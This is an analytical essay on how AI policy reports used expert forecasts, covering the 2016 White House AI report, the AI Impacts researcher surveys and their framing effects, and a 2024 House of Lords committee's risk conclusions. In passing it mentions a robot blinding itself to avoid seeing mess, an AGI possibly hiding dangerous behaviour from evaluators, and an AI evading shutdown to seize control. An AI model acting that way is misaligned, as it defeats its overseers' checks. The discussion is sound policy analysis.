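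The committee's argument works for AI policies that are worth adopting whatever the forecast, but not for those whose value depends on it. Similarly, a driver should replace worn tyres whether or not it is going to snow, but she needs a weather forecast before she buys snow chains, which are a waste of money in a mild winter.

Many policies in 2016 suited both near-term and long-term concerns about AI. The subcommittee quoted at length from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by researchers at Google and elsewhere, which describes a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase to finish sooner, or switches off its own vision so that it finds no mess. Engineers need to prevent such faults in ordinary products, and the same faults could be disastrous in a much more capable machine. People who feared superintelligence asked for similar policies. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research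 Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on controlling superintelligent machines, asked for technical research and advised against broad regulation. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* calls the outcome "very promising" and the recommendations on AGI "reasonable".

The overlap was not complete, however, because the committee's list of policies to adopt whether or not the fears were justified seems to include some precautions in case they were. A government that was sure the fears were baseless would spend less on research into managing the challenges of far more capable machines. That research makes sense for a government that is unsure, so the fears had some influence on the committee's advice.

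How much to spend on safety research depends on how likely the danger is. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with humanity's long-term future, asked for at least 5 per cent of AI funding to go towards making systems safe, robust, understandable and faithful to human values. The federal government was spending about $1.2 billion a year on unclassified AI research, 5 per cent of which was $60 million. Half of this might pay for itself by improving ordinary products, while the other $30 million would be wasted if the fears were baseless. If there were a 1 in 100 chance that the fears were sound, the $30 million would break even by doing about $3 billion worth of good in that case. That is small compared with the damage from a national catastrophe, let alone human extinction. None of the report's 23 recommendations sets aside a share of funding for safety, though the subcommittee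 left most questions about federal research to a companion plan.

If the fears are justified, the right choice on some policies might even be the opposite of what it would otherwise be. The subcommittee wanted more money for AI research in general, and it quoted Jason Furman, the president's chief economist, whose biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it. Faster progress is mostly a gain if there is no long-term danger, but if there is, it also leaves less time to make the machines safe, and a government should be more careful about which research it speeds up. The Future of Life Institute added that developers who believe they are in a race have a reason to cut corners on safety, and it asked for policies that would encourage them to cooperate.

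Even the policies that make sense either way are enough only if lessons from today's systems also apply to much more capable ones. At one of the workshops Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that the best protection against unintended outcomes was to list many of them and test for each. That approach suits a program that captions photographs. Andrew Critch of MIRI warned in his submission that nobody should develop superintelligent machines by trial and error. He wanted a theory that would let people reason about such a machine before they ran it, even as a test. If he was right, many years of good work on problems like caption errors could leave an important part of the problem unaddressed.

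The argument also assumes that there will be time to change course, which depends on when General AI arrives. If protections take 20 years to develop and General AI is 60 years away, a government can spend the next decade on present problems and still develop them in time. If General AI is 24 years away, as the survey's median implied, work has to start within four years. President Obama took the relaxed view in an interview with *Wired* that MIRI quotes. He thought it prudent to look out for benchmarks of general intelligence, and expected that if it developed over "three decades, five decades", later generations would "see it coming and figure it out". Like Etzioni's later plan for canaries, this view relied on warning signs appearing long before General AI.

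The committee also put its conclusion more modestly. It accepted that it was prudent to give some attention to harmful superintelligence, but wrote that such concerns "should not be the main driver of public policy for AI". That was a sound judgement in 2016, when judges were already using apparently biased software in sentencing and nobody knew how to build General AI. The claim that these concerns should have "little impact on current policy" is much stronger. A government could safely act on it only if it had good reason to think that the danger was distant, that there would be long warning, and that its present safety work would carry over to later systems. The committee gave little evidence for any of these.

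### Watching for milestones

A government that delays preparing needs a way to tell when to start, and the subcommittee addressed this well. It wrote that surveys of experts are especially useful when researchers repeat them often enough to measure how opinion changes. It also suggested forecasting tournaments, in which participants have a financial incentive to be accurate. It foresaw that competition might make companies more secretive, making progress harder for outsiders to follow.

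The subcommittee also asked researchers how officials could recognise that General AI was getting closer. Some would look for a single system that could handle a wider range of loosely defined tasks, such as a robot that does routine housework as well as a person. Others would look for one method that does the work of several. A third group named specific technical problems, most often transfer learning, in which a program applies what it learned from one task to new ones. For example, a model that had learned to translate English into Spanish might quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. A single language model can now do all of these things, so officials using the list would have had a useful signal well before 2036.

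Three of the recommendations dealt with monitoring, but none of these included a survey. The report recommended that the subcommittee watch for milestones and report regularly to senior officials, that the government follow progress in other countries, and that companies tell the government how likely they were to reach milestones soon.

There is little public sign that the government followed the recommendation. A new administration took office three months after the report came out. The subcommittee still existed in 2018, when NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, named it in a notice about a consultation on the companion research plan. According to *Trends in Responses to the RFI* (2020), a paper from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, the 2019 update largely kept the 2016 plan and added a strategy on partnerships between government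 and industry. None of this amounts to tracking milestones or polling experts. The subcommittee may have reported in private, since the recommendation was only to "consider" reporting to the public. The best-known repeated surveys came from outside government.

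## The AI Impacts surveys of published AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked AI researchers nearly the same questions in four surveys. The series began five months before the report of the White House subcommittee, which wanted researchers to repeat their surveys often enough to show how opinion changes. Official reports, including British ones, cite this series more than any other.

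The newest round dates from 2024. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarizes the results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Earlier forecasts show what researchers believed in 2016, 2022 or 2023, so a report that quotes them as current will probably make human-level AI sound further off than researchers now think it is.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a separate team's 2019 survey of a similar group. The survey used a definition of human-level AI that is easier to meet, so its forecast date is only roughly comparable with the others. A dash in the table marks a missing figure.

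| Survey | Replies | Response rate | HLMI, 10% | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 10% | FAOL, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 (historical) | 352 | 21% | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2136 |
| 2019, Zhang and colleagues (historical) | 524 | 20% | – | 2060 | – | – |
| 2022 (historical) | 738 | 17% | 2029 | 2060 | – | 2164 |
| 2023 (historical) | 2,778 | 15% | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |
| 2024 (newest) | 1,580 | – | – | – | – | – |

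Some of these dates differ by a year or two between publications. For example, AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* put the 2022 median date for HLMI at 2059, and Grace and colleagues later put it at 2060. A report that quotes 2059 and one that quotes 2060 are relying on the same survey answers.

The median date for HLMI moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI Impacts had also started inviting authors from four more publication venues, but authors from the original two gave much the same answers as everyone else, so the wider sample doesn't explain the jump. Over the same period, forecasts for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved only one year earlier on average. Respondents' views about HLMI seem to have been much less settled than their views about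 these nearer tasks.

Zhang and colleagues asked when machines would collectively be able to do more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Machines should reach that point well before they meet the 2016 definition, which required them to do every task better and more cheaply, yet the median date was almost the same as in 2016. Either forecasts had moved later by 2019, or respondents took little notice of the definition. Zhang and colleagues also asked the people who had answered in 2016 again, using the original definition. The 49 whose answers they could match had moved their joint median date from 2062 to 2076, though a change of that size in so small a group could be chance. This is rare evidence about whether individual researchers change their minds, because the main comparisons between rounds involve largely different people.

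Of the 524 replies, 296 contained usable forecasts. Most of the others skipped the forecasting questions, and 12 gave impossible answers, with probabilities that fell over time. The 2060 date therefore comes from 11 per cent of the people contacted.

### From three answers to one curve

AI Impacts collects email addresses for everyone who published at certain venues in the previous year. In 2016 and 2022 it used NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and wrote to about 20,000 people. Many of these researchers are not senior. The median respondent in 2016 had worked in the field for six years, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). Neither seniority nor citation count made much difference to the dates respondents gave.

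AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace's October 2025 defence of the survey method, describes how the team recruits participants. The 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The team sent several reminders and paid participants $50. Before the survey, it had test respondents think aloud as they answered, to learn how they understood the questions.

The survey software then randomly assigns each person's questions. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about HLMI and 774 answered the one about FAOL, so reporting that "2,778 researchers" predicted HLMI by 2047 overstates the number by more than a thousand. Half of the respondents got fixed-years questions throughout and half got fixed-probabilities questions. Because assignment is random, a large difference between the groups' answers must come from the questions rather than the people.

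Each person's three answers are points on a curve that the team has to fill in. It uses a gamma curve, which starts at zero today and climbs smoothly towards 100 per cent. Two adjustable numbers control its shape and how far it stretches into the future. If someone gives probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for t₁, t₂ and t₃ years ahead, the team chooses the gamma curve F that makes this sum as small as possible:

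(F(t₁) − p₁)² + (F(t₂) − p₂)² + (F(t₃) − p₃)²

The aggregate forecast for any year is the mean of everyone's F for that year.

Suppose Dana gets the fixed-probabilities form, and answers that HLMI will reach a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance in 3, 20 and 66 years. Eli gets the fixed-years form, and gives HLMI a 3 per cent chance within 10 years, 9 per cent within 20 and 26 per cent within 40. Gamma curves can match both sets of answers closely, and they give roughly these probabilities:

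| Years ahead | Dana | Eli | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29% | 3% | 16% |
| 20 | 50% | 9% | 30% |
| 40 | 75% | 26% | 51% |
| 80 | 94% | 59% | 77% |

Their joint forecast reaches 10 per cent after about 6 years and 50 per cent after about 39. Eli's curve takes 21 years to reach 10 per cent, so the early part of the joint forecast comes almost entirely from Dana's. The late part depends mostly on Eli's, so the joint forecast takes about 124 years to reach 90 per cent, while Dana's curve takes 66. Eli said nothing about dates more than 40 years away, so his 59 per cent in the last row comes entirely from the choice of a gamma curve.

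Similarly, the 2023 aggregate forecast gave a 10 per cent chance of HLMI by 2027, four years ahead. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reports the median raw answers. The median answer on the fixed-probabilities form was 5 years for a 10 per cent chance, and on the fixed-years form it was a 10 per cent chance within 10 years. The aggregate was earlier than both because a minority expected HLMI very soon. At least 15 per cent of the people given the fixed-years form thought HLMI was at least 50 per cent likely within 10 years.

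It is still accurate to say that researchers as a group give a 10 per cent chance by 2027, but not that the typical researcher does. A reader who doesn't know which researchers to believe, and so trusts them all equally, should average their probabilities, including those from researchers with short timelines.

Adamczewski prefers to take the median probability for each year, which gives later dates at the start of the curve and earlier ones at the end, but he has very little confidence that this is better. The fitting matters less, since the aggregate forecast hardly changed when he replaced the gamma curves with ones that pass through all three points. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it often misses one of the points, sometimes badly. For one person who gave a 90 per cent chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98 per cent.

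### Seventeen years or thirty-four

The fixed-years form produced later dates in every round. In 2023, the median date for an even chance of HLMI was 2057 among respondents who used that form and 2040 among those who used the fixed-probabilities form. The published date of 2047 combines answers from both forms.

*Some survey results!* (Grace, 2017) reports plain medians for the 2016 answers, which allow a simpler comparison. The median answer was 40 years among respondents asked when HLMI would become 50 per cent likely, and 30 per cent among those asked how likely it was within 40 years. If respondents had simply been reporting firm views, the second group's median would have been about 50 per cent.

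Nobody knows which form gives more accurate forecasts, so AI Impacts combines them. This is sensible, but it complicates comparisons with older surveys. Müller and Bostrom used only the fixed-probabilities form, so their date of 2040 should be compared with the 2016 answers to that form, for which Grace gives a date of 2057. The 2016 date was later even though machine learning had advanced a good deal between the surveys. Grace attributes this partly to her team's stricter definition.

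### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

The 69-year gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates in 2023 probably comes from the questions themselves. The gap was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one sample. The two questions went to random selections from the same pool of researchers, so it is also unlikely that one group was simply more optimistic than the other.

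The FAOL question comes at the end of a sequence. Respondents first say when machines will be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then think of an occupation that will be among the last to go, and say when that will happen. Finally, they give a date for all occupations. By then they have thought about a job that is hard to automate, whereas someone answering the HLMI question might not think of any particular task.

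The 2016 results fit this explanation. Among researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates, those who got the HLMI question gave an even chance that machines would do every task within 30 years. Those who got the occupations questions put the automation of AI researchers at 109 years and of all jobs at 104 years, which is inconsistent because all jobs include AI research. They expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers in about 10 years, so the word "occupation" does not make every forecast later, and its effect seems to depend on which occupation people are thinking about.

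If this is the main cause, neither date is a settled belief. The same researchers would say 2047 or 2116 depending on what they had just been thinking about, so either date quoted alone reflects the questionnaire as well as their opinion. Sarma and colleagues also attribute the gap to framing.

Respondents might instead think that an occupation is more than its tasks. A surgeon operates, but also takes responsibility, calms the family and decides when not to operate. Strictly speaking, these are all tasks too, and respondents are instructed to ignore whether anyone would adopt the machines, but they may not read the questions so strictly. If this explanation is correct, both dates can be right, and a report should quote 2047 for what machines will be capable of and 2116 for the end of human employment.

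The two questions also differ in their instructions, though this can't explain much of the gap. The HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption", while the FAOL question doesn't. The later date could therefore include the chance that a war or some other disaster stops progress. If so, 2047 is a conditional forecast, and anyone who quotes it should state the condition. But in Adamczewski's reconstruction, the FAOL forecast reaches 20 per cent in 2051, by which time the HLMI forecast is above 50 per cent. For disruption alone to account for that, respondents would have to think it at least 60 per cent likely that a disaster would stop progress within 28 years.

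AI Impacts also estimates the date in a third way, by asking researchers how much of the progress towards human-level performance in their own area has happened since they started working in it, and assuming that progress will continue at the same rate. In 2023 the median result was 19 years, much closer to the HLMI forecast of 24 years than to the FAOL forecast of 93. This only weakly supports the earlier date, because HLMI requires machines to master every area and so depends more on the slowest area than on the median one.

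The order of the questions and the hard cases they bring to mind probably explain most of the gap. AI Impacts could test this by asking some respondents about all occupations without the earlier questions, or asking others to name the hardest task before they give a date for HLMI.

Readers mostly see only the HLMI date. Adamczewski checked 20 publications that cited the preprint of the 2023 survey. Seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL; six of these gave only HLMI, and one gave both. AI Impacts acknowledged in 2022 that its own headline date left out the FAOL answers "biasedly", but others who quote the date rarely repeat such a warning.

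Adamczewski pools the two sets of answers with equal weight. His method of averaging gives a 20 per cent chance that machines can do all tasks or occupations by 2048, a 50 per cent chance by 2073 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. A single forecast is harder to quote selectively, but 2073 is a compromise between two groups who gave very different answers, and few people may think that date is right.

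The FAOL forecast has this problem even on its own. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents who gave probabilities near zero and another who gave probabilities near 100 per cent. The average crosses 50 per cent early in the next century but doesn't reach 80 per cent until 2843, because the respondents near zero keep it low. An official who must be brief would do better to give both median dates with their definitions than to choose one or blend them.

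### Extremely bad outcomes

In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that the long-run effect of HLMI would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean was higher, and fell from 14 per cent in 2022 to 9 per cent in 2023. Many respondents gave substantial probabilities to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. In 2023, 68 per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad one.

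Respondents also get one of three more specific questions. The next table compares the answers from 2023.

| What the question asks about | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI having an extremely bad long-run effect | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same | 10% | 51% |

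The last row should not be the highest, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, and it cannot be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered the two questions, so individuals did not necessarily make this mistake, but the wording raised the numbers. Perhaps a stated cause makes a disaster easier to imagine. Writers can accurately quote either 5 or 10 per cent from the same survey, depending on how alarming a figure they want.

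Wording cannot explain all the differences between surveys. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at the same two conferences, using almost the same description of an extremely bad outcome, and the median was 2 per cent.

All of these figures cover other outcomes as well as extinction. AI Impacts acknowledges that it doesn't know how much of the 5 per cent refers to literal extinction and how much to permanent disempowerment or something else. Some respondents wrote in comments that they had other disasters in mind. An official report therefore misstates the result if it says "experts see a 5 per cent chance of human extinction", even though the number is correct.

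People may also write "5 per cent" when they mean something much smaller. In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, members of the public gave estimates of the risk of extinction from AI that were nearly a million times lower when they saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts replies that someone who believes in a one-in-a-million risk and wants a round percentage would write 0 or 1, not 5. It adds that the people in its survey who had thought most about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. This is a good reply, though giving some AI researchers the "1 in X" version would easily settle the matter.

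In 2023, 55 per cent of respondents thought that concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Yet 70 per cent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority than it had, up from about half in 2016. Someone can hold both views, just as an engineer can think that the public misunderstands nuclear power and still want more money spent on reactor safety.

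### Who answers

Only 15 per cent of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took the survey, and critics suspect that those who worry about AI were more likely to reply. AI Impacts says that 15 per cent is normal for a survey of this size. A review of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26 per cent, but the expected rate for invitation lists as long as this one is about 10 per cent. A recent survey of AI researchers that used a similar method had a response rate of 4 per cent. These comparisons show that AI Impacts did well at getting responses, but a survey with a normal response rate can still be biased.

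Its other checks are more useful. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95 per cent reached the end, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. Only about 10 per cent said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Most importantly, people who had given the subject little or very little thought also gave a median of 5 per cent for extinction or disempowerment, a result that an influx of activists could not have produced.

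These checks are weaker against the opposite bias, people staying away because they think the subject is silly or harmful. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, refused to take part, much as Dreyfus had refused Müller and Bostrom. In 2024 AI Impacts provided a link where people who declined could explain why. Twelve did, and two of them said they declined partly to prevent consequences they expected from such research, namely campaigns to slow AI progress and attention going to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Twelve people out of tens of thousands are too few to show how common such worries are.

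In 2023, 58 per cent of respondents gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome. If fewer than 49 per cent of the people who didn't reply would have done the same, the median for everyone contacted would fall below 5 per cent. Nothing AI Impacts has measured rules out such a modest difference between the two groups. Non-response casts much less doubt on the finding that serious concern is common in the field, because more than 1,500 published researchers did give at least 5 per cent. The survey is strong evidence for that finding, but weaker evidence that the typical researcher's figure is exactly 5 per cent.

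AI Impacts has found some differences between the people who reply and those who don't. In 2023 women were about two thirds as likely to reply as researchers in general, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. They made up only about a tenth of the people contacted, so this can't have changed the results much. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84 per cent as likely to reply. They expected HLMI sooner and gave higher chances of extinction or disempowerment, so respondents in a representative sample would probably be a little more alarmed.

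In 2016, researchers who had studied in Asia gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 30 years, while those who had studied in North America gave it an even chance within 74 years. The headline figure of 45 years didn't show this 44-year gap, and it would have been different with a different mix of nationalities. Respondents didn't seem to know how much they disagreed. Grace reported that more than half guessed their own timeline differed "not much" from the typical AI researcher's.

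Critics also point to the funding, and to AI Impacts' links with people who work on reducing existential risk. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Grace replies that such work is easy to fund, and that much of the money goes to respondents to reduce bias. In 2022 she also tried invitations with different logos, including that of MIRI, which is well known for its fears about AI, and saw no clear effect on the response rate. She says this was not a careful experiment. A better one would offer a random group of researchers much more than $50. If many more of them replied and their answers were the same, the worry about non-response would largely disappear.

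### Knowing AI and knowing the future

Even a perfectly representative sample of AI researchers might forecast badly. Training a neural network is a different skill from predicting what the whole field will achieve in thirty years, which also depends on money, politics and the supply of chips. Grace and colleagues say that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. They add that the answers vary so widely that most must be far from correct, and that large framing effects also suggest inaccuracy.

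The surveys have two main defences. The first is that any government decision to regulate AI, or to leave it alone, depends on a guess about how the technology will develop, and thousands of AI researchers probably guess better than a few officials who don't know the technology. The FAQ nonetheless advises readers to treat the figures as rough estimates, and to respond with more careful study before acting on the exact numbers. The FAQ also gives the second defence, which is that the survey disproves the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. This holds even if the forecasts are inaccurate.

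The other defence is that an average of many poor guesses can be quite accurate, because guesses that are too early cancel out guesses that are too late. But if most people make the same mistake, averaging doesn't remove it, and inviting another 20,000 researchers who share it wouldn't help. There is some sign that AI experts do make the same mistake. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that over the previous 18 months their forecasts had generally been too slow.

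## From a UK government paper to a House of Lords verdict

In February 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published a report on large language models. The report's seven paragraphs on existential risk included one numerical probability, a 10 per cent chance of human-level intelligence by 2035, which came from a discussion paper the British government had published the previous October. The committee concluded that existential risks were "highly likely" not to materialise within ten years and must not distract the government from opportunities and more immediate risks.

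### Three surveys in a footnote

The UK government's *Frontier AI* was a discussion paper for the AI safety summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. Officials said it was not government policy. The paper reported that several leading AI companies were trying to build AI agents that could do most economically valuable tasks better than human experts, and that these companies thought they might succeed by the end of the decade. It then cited some surveys of "published machine learning researchers" in which the median respondent gave a "greater than 10%" chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2035, and added that these surveys had attracted criticism.

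Nobody can trace this figure to a single survey, because the footnote cites three: the 2016 and 2022 rounds by AI Impacts and the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues. The footnote includes their response rates, critics' view that the 2022 round's 17 per cent was too low, and a caution that the other two might also have unmeasured biases. It does not mention that Zhang and colleagues used a definition of human-level AI that is easier to meet.

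The year 2035 does not seem to come from any of the three surveys. AI Impacts' aggregate forecast reached 10 per cent by 2025 in the 2016 survey and by 2029 in the 2022 survey. Officials probably picked 2035 as a round date by which the median respondent in every survey had passed 10 per cent. If so, their statement is correct but does not show how far above 10 per cent the median respondents were. A straight line between the 10 and 50 per cent dates gives about 21 per cent by 2035 for the 2016 survey and 18 per cent for the 2022 survey. These figures are averages across respondents, and the median respondent may have given a lower one.

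Officials balanced the figure by writing that "many, if not most" other researchers did not expect AI to match human performance generally within twenty years and did not agree that it was a concern. They cited a survey of researchers in language processing and a magazine article by Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims that AGI is near.

The contrast is smaller than it appears. The median forecast in the three surveys was around 2060, so the typical respondent did not expect human-level AI within twenty years either.

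The UK government accepted that many experts thought a loss of human control over AI very unlikely, and that others thought it could be permanent and catastrophic. It concluded that the risks it had described needed further research "regardless of likelihood".

### Five ways 2030 could go

*Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, a companion paper, came from the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which had consulted more than 50 experts. GO-Science was sceptical about surveys because their differing questions and definitions make them hard to compare, and some suffer from small samples, poor design or selection bias. Surveys from 2011 to 2022 had put the date by which human-level AI had a 50 per cent chance of arriving anywhere from 2040 to 2068. The experts GO-Science consulted gave dates for a first AGI from 2025 to 2070, and some said never. Several people at leading AI companies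 thought some form of AGI possible within five to ten years, but GO-Science pointed out that such companies gain investors and users by seeming close to a breakthrough.

GO-Science described five futures for 2030 instead of trying to choose among these dates. The futures differ in how capable AI is, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how well countries cooperate.

| Scenario | The state of AI in 2030 |
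|---|---|
| Unpredictable advanced AI | Open-source developers release highly capable autonomous agents. Accidents and attacks follow, along with rapid scientific discoveries. |
| AI disrupts the workforce | Capable but fairly narrow systems automate jobs in some sectors, and the public turns against them. |
| AI "Wild West" | Many moderately capable systems are in circulation, and the authorities cannot keep up with fraud and other misuse. |
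| Advanced AI on a knife edge | A large company launches a system that seems to be AGI. Evaluators cannot tell whether it is hiding dangerous behaviour. |
| AI disappoints | Progress is slow, mistakes persist and investors move on. |

A policymaker can use these scenarios to see where a proposal would fail. For instance, strict licensing of the largest companies might help a lot if one of them had built an apparent AGI, but it would do much less if open-source developers across several countries had made the breakthrough.

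GO-Science called the five futures plausible but gave them no probabilities, so they are not a forecast. Its fuller *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* explains that largely benign scenarios were deliberately left out, which means that counting the scenarios would overstate the odds of trouble. But the set does show that government scientists thought it worth preparing for something like AGI within seven years.

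GO-Science defined existential risk as a risk of human extinction or societal collapse. It found "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future AI could pose such a threat if people misused it, failed to control it or gave it the wrong goals. It added that many experts thought this very unlikely. An AI system would have to gain control over something like weapons or financial systems, defeat countermeasures and avoid being switched off.

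The claim that evidence cannot rule something out is weak, since the same is true of many far-fetched dangers. Still, anyone who wants to dismiss the possibility has to give some reason for doing so. GO-Science also gave some support to the other side, writing that focusing on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones would be inefficient.

### What the committee changed

The Lords committee used the annex as a source on unexpected leaps in AI capability. In its paragraphs on existential risk, it used the discussion paper instead and condensed the passage on timelines into one sentence.

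| | UK government, October 2023 | Lords committee, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | Published machine-learning researchers | "Industry respondents" |
| Chance of human-level AI by 2035 | Median respondent above 10% | 10% |
| Source given | Three surveys | The government paper |
| Doubts about the surveys | Noted in the text, explained in a footnote | None |
| The other side | Many or most other researchers do not expect it within twenty years | Others say it is "not likely" |

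The description of the respondents is wrong, or at best misleading. All three surveys invited people because they had published at leading machine-learning conferences, regardless of employer. Company researchers publish there too, so some respondents must have worked in industry, but none of the surveys specifically targeted industry. The committee may have used "industry" loosely to mean the field. It may also have combined two adjacent sentences in the government paper, one about what AI companies believed and the other about what researchers had said in the surveys.

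The label "industry respondents" matters because the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee had given its readers reasons to distrust industry. It opened its chapter on risk by warning that some organisations might have an interest in emphasising or playing down the dangers. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, had also told the committee that big companies might distract policymakers with "far-off, improbable risks" while shaping the rules to suit themselves. A reader who remembered this would naturally discount a forecast with that label.

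The change from "greater than 10%" to "10 per cent" turned a minimum into an estimate. The committee also left out the sceptics' time limit. These researchers did not expect human-level AI within twenty years, but the committee reported only that they thought it unlikely.

There is no sign that the committee tried to slant the evidence. Leaving out the criticism of the surveys made the figure look more reliable than it had in the government paper, which does little to support a case for worrying less. The changes look like the ordinary result of citing research second-hand, from a document that mentions it. Anyone who opened the three surveys would have seen who the respondents were, and that two of the surveys gave dates before 2030 for a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI.

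In January 2024, while the committee was finishing its work, AI Impacts released the results of a newer survey, conducted in 2023. Its aggregate forecast gave a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2027. The committee's footnotes show that it consulted the government paper on 21 December 2023 and was still checking other web pages four days before the Lords ordered the report to be printed on 29 January. Even so, it would be harsh to blame the committee for missing a preprint that was a few weeks old.

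The eight-year gap between 2035 and 2027 also exaggerates how much opinion had changed. The 2022 survey had already given 2029, so most of the gap came from how officials had summarised the older results. The more important change was in the probabilities for later years. A straight line through the new survey's dates gives about a 26 per cent chance by 2035. If the committee had written "one in four within about a decade", it would have found it harder to move on so quickly.

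### From 10 per cent to a remote chance

After the survey figure, the committee quoted two more witnesses. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute thought current AI was "meaningfully different" from anything that could pose an existential risk, and a Microsoft policy director expected AI safety to mature. In the next paragraph, which begins "This indicates", the committee concluded that there is a "remote chance" that existential risks will materialise, that it is "almost certain" they will not do so within three years, and that it seems "highly likely" they will not within a decade.

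The evidence before these words includes no estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe. To derive one from a date for human-level AI, the committee needed to judge how dangerous such AI would be, and it gave no numerical estimate of that danger.

The report's table of risks comes from the government's National Risk Register and grades harm by deaths, injuries and cost, from "minor" to "catastrophic" (more than 1,000 deaths). The table does not show likelihood, and the committee explained that it does not cover existential risk.

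However, the phrases match those of the probability yardstick, a scale that British intelligence analysts use so that words such as "likely" mean roughly the same thing to everyone. GO-Science printed it at the end of its annex. The committee did not define the phrases in these paragraphs, but if it was following the yardstick, they have the following meanings.

| Phrase | Range on the yardstick | What the committee applied it to | Implied chance of existential harm |
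|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | Existential risks materialising, with no date | 0–5% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | Their not materialising within three years | 0–5% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Their not materialising within ten years | 10–20% |

These cannot all be right. If the chance of a catastrophe within ten years is at least 10 per cent, the chance of one at any time must be at least as high, which is more than "remote". The committee would also have been dismissing a danger that it thought had at least a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2034, which it surely did not intend.

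The committee may have been using "highly likely" as people do in conversation, where it can mean 99 per cent. Alternatively, the committee, or someone drafting for it, may have converted the survey figure into words and then applied those words to existential risk. A 10 per cent chance of human-level intelligence by 2035 is a 90 per cent chance of no human-level intelligence by then, which is "highly likely" on the yardstick. The second explanation is a guess, because the committee did not show its working, but it would account for why the ten-year judgement is so much less reassuring than the other two.

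GO-Science had a similar problem. In its summary it wrote that many experts considered an existential threat from AI "highly unlikely", which means 10 to 20 per cent on the yardstick in the same document. In the main text it described the same opinion as "very low likelihood", a phrase experts usually use for probabilities below that range.

Based on the surveys, the committee could have made a clearer statement and written "almost certain" for ten years as well as for three. If human-level AI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2035, and AI Impacts' median of 5 per cent for an extremely bad outcome is right, the chance of both is 0.5 per cent. With the newer figure of 26 per cent for arrival by 2035, it is 1.3 per cent. Both results are well inside the yardstick's lowest band. This rough estimate leaves out dangers from AI below human level, and some of the bad outcomes it includes would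 fall short of extinction or come after 2035.

"Remote chance" is harder to defend with no time limit. If human-level AI is sure to come eventually, the median respondent's 5 per cent is at the top of the band, and 38 per cent of respondents in 2023 gave 10 per cent or more. The committee's phrase therefore fits the views of the less worried half of the field.

The report's executive summary goes further than the paragraphs it summarises. In it, the committee called concerns about existential risk "exaggerated", a word that does not appear in those paragraphs. To show that a concern is exaggerated, one has to say what the worried people believe and why their estimate is too high. Many of them would accept that the chance is below 5 per cent and still find that alarming, given what is at stake. The committee mentioned only likelihood in its conclusion, although it had quoted estimates of 2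 to 5 billion deaths from a nuclear war and more than 7 billion from the worst biological disaster as comparisons for what AI might do.

### Three years, chosen in advance

The three-year horizon was part of the inquiry's design. Before any witness had spoken at the first hearing, on 12 September 2023, the chair, Baroness Stowell of Beeston, announced that the inquiry would concentrate on how language models were likely to develop over the next three years (House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). She wanted to look at "the here and now" and judge whether the government's plans for regulation were adequate.

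The three-year horizon was a sensible way to keep a huge subject manageable. It also resembles official practice, since the National Risk Register looks two years ahead for malicious risks and five for others. But the horizon was a decision about what to study and wasn't based on evidence about AI. The committee concluded that existential risks were almost certain not to arrive within three years, which few people who worry about those risks would have disputed. Those people mostly argue that preparation takes a long time, and a short horizon leaves that argument out.

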